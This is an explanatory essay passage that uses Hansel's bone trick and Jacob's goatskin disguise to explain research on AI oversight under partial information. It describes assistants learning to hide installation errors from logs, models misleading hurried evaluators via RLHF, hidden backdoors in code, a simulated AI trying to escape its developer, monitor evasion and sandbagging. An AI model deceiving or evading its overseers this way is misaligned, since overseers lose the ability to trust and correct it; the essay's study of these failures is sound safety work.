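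(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

One touch lowers her confidence that Hansel is fat enough to eat from 80 percent to 17 percent, so she keeps feeding him. Her arithmetic is correct, and she is right that the bone is thin, but she is wrong about how the reading came about because she thinks the bone is his finger.

Now suppose she knows that Hansel always holds out a bone. A bone feels thin whatever he weighs, so she learns nothing about his weight from feeling it and stays at 80 percent, but at least she no longer believes something false.

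Even a mild suspicion would help her. If she thought there was a 10 percent chance that he was showing her a bone, whatever his weight, a thin reading would leave her 38 percent confident that he was fat, instead of 17 percent. If she thought he would use a bone only when he was fat, she would be 81 percent confident, because a thin reading would then be very slight evidence that he was fat.

### Looking good to the overseer

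In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when an overseer who sees only part of what matters trains an AI system. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method in which people compare a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Earlier theory assumed that these people could see everything that mattered.

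In one example, an AI assistant installs software and a human evaluator judges its work by reading a log. If an installation fails, the log shows an error message unless the assistant has used a command that hides it. When the log doesn't mention a program, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried and hid the failure. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely will rate a hidden failure above a visible one, and the assistant will learn to hide its errors.

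Lang and colleagues distinguish the true return, which is the total value of what happened, from the believed return, which is the evaluator's estimate of that value after seeing the log. They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, standard RLHF favours the behaviour with the highest average believed return, even if another behaviour has a higher true return.

This can go wrong in two ways. In *deceptive inflation*, the system looks better because the evaluator overestimates it more. In *overjustification*, the system makes the evaluator underestimate it less, but does worse work as a result. For example, an assistant might fill the log with details the evaluator doesn't want, just to prove that it installed a program. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

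They prove that if RLHF settles on behaviour that isn't truly the best, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on a simple equation:

average overestimate − average underestimate = average believed return − average true return

The behaviour that RLHF chooses looks at least as good to the evaluator as the best behaviour, but is worse. The evaluator must therefore overestimate it more than the best behaviour, or underestimate it less.

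Hansel's trick makes him seem leaner than he is. If a fat boy is worth 1 to the witch and a lean boy is worth 0, a fat Hansel has a true return of 1 but a believed return of 0.17. Lang and colleagues call such a case "negatively misleading" because it looks worse than it is. Training on the witch's feedback would instead reward seeming fatter, for example by holding out a sausage.

### When it helps to know what the overseer sees

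The witch who knows about the bone illustrates another result from Lang and colleagues. An evaluator who knows exactly how a system behaves, and reasons perfectly, will be right about its value on average. If 80 of every 100 captives are fat and all of them hold out bones, she gives each one an 80 percent chance of being fat, which is correct for the group, but she can't tell which 20 are lean. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic because real evaluators don't know a system's behaviour that well.

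More practically, developers could account for the evaluator's limited view when they interpret the feedback. If they know an evaluator distrusts short logs, for example, they can avoid treating a low rating as proof of bad work. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated versions of their software examples. Standard RLHF found the best behaviour in none of them, and the adjusted method found it in three.

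The adjusted method failed in a version of the example with hidden errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors, so the feedback determines only an average value for the two cases. Many different sets of preferences fit that average, including one that values hiding errors very highly, and more feedback of the same kind can't resolve the ambiguity. The theory predicted a similar ambiguity in one of the three successful cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

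Where there is no such ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes about what the evaluator wants. Developers would still have to find out what those beliefs are, which differ from person to person. In some cases no feedback would work. Lang and colleagues describe one where a good outcome and a worse one look identical to the evaluator, and the action that leads to the worse one produces that appearance more reliably. Any reward for the good outcome then favours the wrong action.

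### Evaluators with three minutes

An evaluator can also have all the information and too little time to use it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF teaches models to exploit this. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then had people judge the models' work from before and after RLHF.

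For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to choose between two answers. They could see the passage and the model's argument, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), too long to read carefully in that time. Wen and colleagues tried two rewards for this task, one based on judgments of similar answers and one on general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

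| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers hardly became more accurate, but people approved them more often. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than random guessing.

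The programming result has a fairly clear explanation. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The trained model's wrong programs often passed the evaluators' own tests, and they were harder to read, which made evaluators rely on those tests even more. On the reading task, the model became better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer.

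Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined this experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that much of the result may come from major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

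The reported bugs affected how the models learned, so the evaluators presumably did make the mistakes in the table. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that hurried people approve wrong answers when a model gets better at arguing for them, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models.

### How far behind an overseer can be

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight depends on the gap in ability between an overseer and the system it checks. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini".

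In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the Guard, as judge, chooses between them. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard inspects the program. In Wargames, a simulated AI tries to escape from the company that built it while a monitor tries to stop it.

Engels and colleagues rated the models using Elo, a system from chess in which a player 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. Each model had a general rating, based on how users of a public website compared its answers with those of other chatbots, and separate ratings as Guard and Houdini in each game.

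They then used these results to estimate the success of *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed for the oversight to work. The estimates below are for a total gap of 400 points in general rating and assume the best number of steps.

| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
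|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Helps both sides, but Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Helps the judge, with little effect on the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Helps both sides, but Houdinis more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Helps Guards, with little effect on Houdinis | 9.4% |

Success rates generally fall further as the gap grows. Debate's 51.7 percent is barely better than the 50 percent a judge would get by guessing, though it is much higher than the other results.

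The figure for Backdoor Code is hard to reconcile with the games, in which even the strongest Houdinis won only about half the time against the weakest Guards. The estimate may be so much lower because it assumes that the trends continue in a straight line. Engels and colleagues also told the models to act as villains instead of training them to deceive, and they tested each step of oversight separately. The percentages are too uncertain to use as forecasts, but the differences between the games suggest that the kind of test matters as well as the size of the gap.

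The witch is fooled mainly because she lacks information, not general ability. She is old and experienced, and Hansel is a child, but he knows what is in his hand and she doesn't. Being cleverer would help her only if it led her to suspect the bone or look for other evidence. Overseers of AI may be losing such evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

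### What the witch left unused

The witch could have learned more about Hansel even with her poor eyesight. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, its outputs and "other available evidence". The witch relied on the finger even though Hansel's meals were also evidence. He could have thrown some of the food away, but he couldn't change what she knew she had sent him.

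The witch might not have been able to smell whether Hansel was fat or lean, but her sense of smell was keen enough that she should have noticed she was holding a bone. This part of the story has no close equivalent in AI.

Gretel cooked her brother's food and probably knew how he looked, but the witch never asked her, and Gretel would have had good reason to lie. Debate is one proposal for learning from informed witnesses who may be dishonest, since each debater has a reason to expose the other's false claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports using debate to judge answers from a stronger model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is less encouraging about AI judges. In one of its comparisons, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85 to 79 percent,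 although the drop could be due to chance.

Debate would not have helped the witch much, because she had no one who would argue against Hansel. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced AI debaters might also work together to deceive the judge.

The witch's most direct solution was to open the cage and feel Hansel's arms and stomach. Doing this every morning risked letting him escape, but once a week would have been enough. Lang and colleagues similarly suggest combining a few difficult evaluations of AI based on full information with many easier ones based on a partial view. They also suggest letting evaluators ask the system about what they can't see, but developers can't be sure that the answers are honest, as in the problem of the diamond and the camera.

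Opening the cage could also stand for looking inside a model. In an essay on controlling the motivations of advanced AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes studying a system's outward behaviour from using "transparency tools", which give people some access to its internal processes. He is optimistic about how much developers can learn from behaviour alone, because they can test an AI in far more situations than they could a person. But he warns that they may be unable to judge the behaviour they see, and may reward an AI for lies they can't detect.

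Transparency tools have limits too. Carlsmith points out that a superhuman system might think in concepts that people can't understand. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that was almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. On the model from their own disputed experiment, the probe did little better than guessing.

### Isaac and the goatskins

A second source of evidence isn't always enough, as another story about an overseer with dim eyes shows. In Genesis 27, Isaac is old and blind. He plans to bless his elder son, Esau, who is hairy, and sends him to hunt game for a meal. Isaac's wife, Rebekah, wants their smooth-skinned younger son, Jacob, to get the blessing. She dresses Jacob in Esau's clothes, covers his hands and neck with goatskin, and cooks goat meat the way Isaac likes it.

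Isaac is a much better examiner than the witch. He asks how his son found the game so quickly, then feels him and says, "The voice is Jacob's voice, but the hands are the hands of Esau." He asks whether he is Esau, and Jacob says he is. Isaac eats the meat, smells the clothes and gives Jacob the blessing.

Touch, taste and smell all favoured Esau, and only hearing favoured Jacob. But Rebekah had prepared the skins, the meat and the clothes, so the agreement among those three senses showed only that she had been thorough. She had done nothing about the voice. The conflict was itself a clue, because neither brother would normally have both Jacob's voice and hairy hands, but Jacob in disguise would.

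The evaluators in the auditing game for sandbagging made a similar mistake when they trusted Cedar's transcripts over the probes that suggested deception. But they had more reason to doubt the probes, which had also raised false alarms, than Isaac had to doubt Jacob's voice, which he had heard for years.
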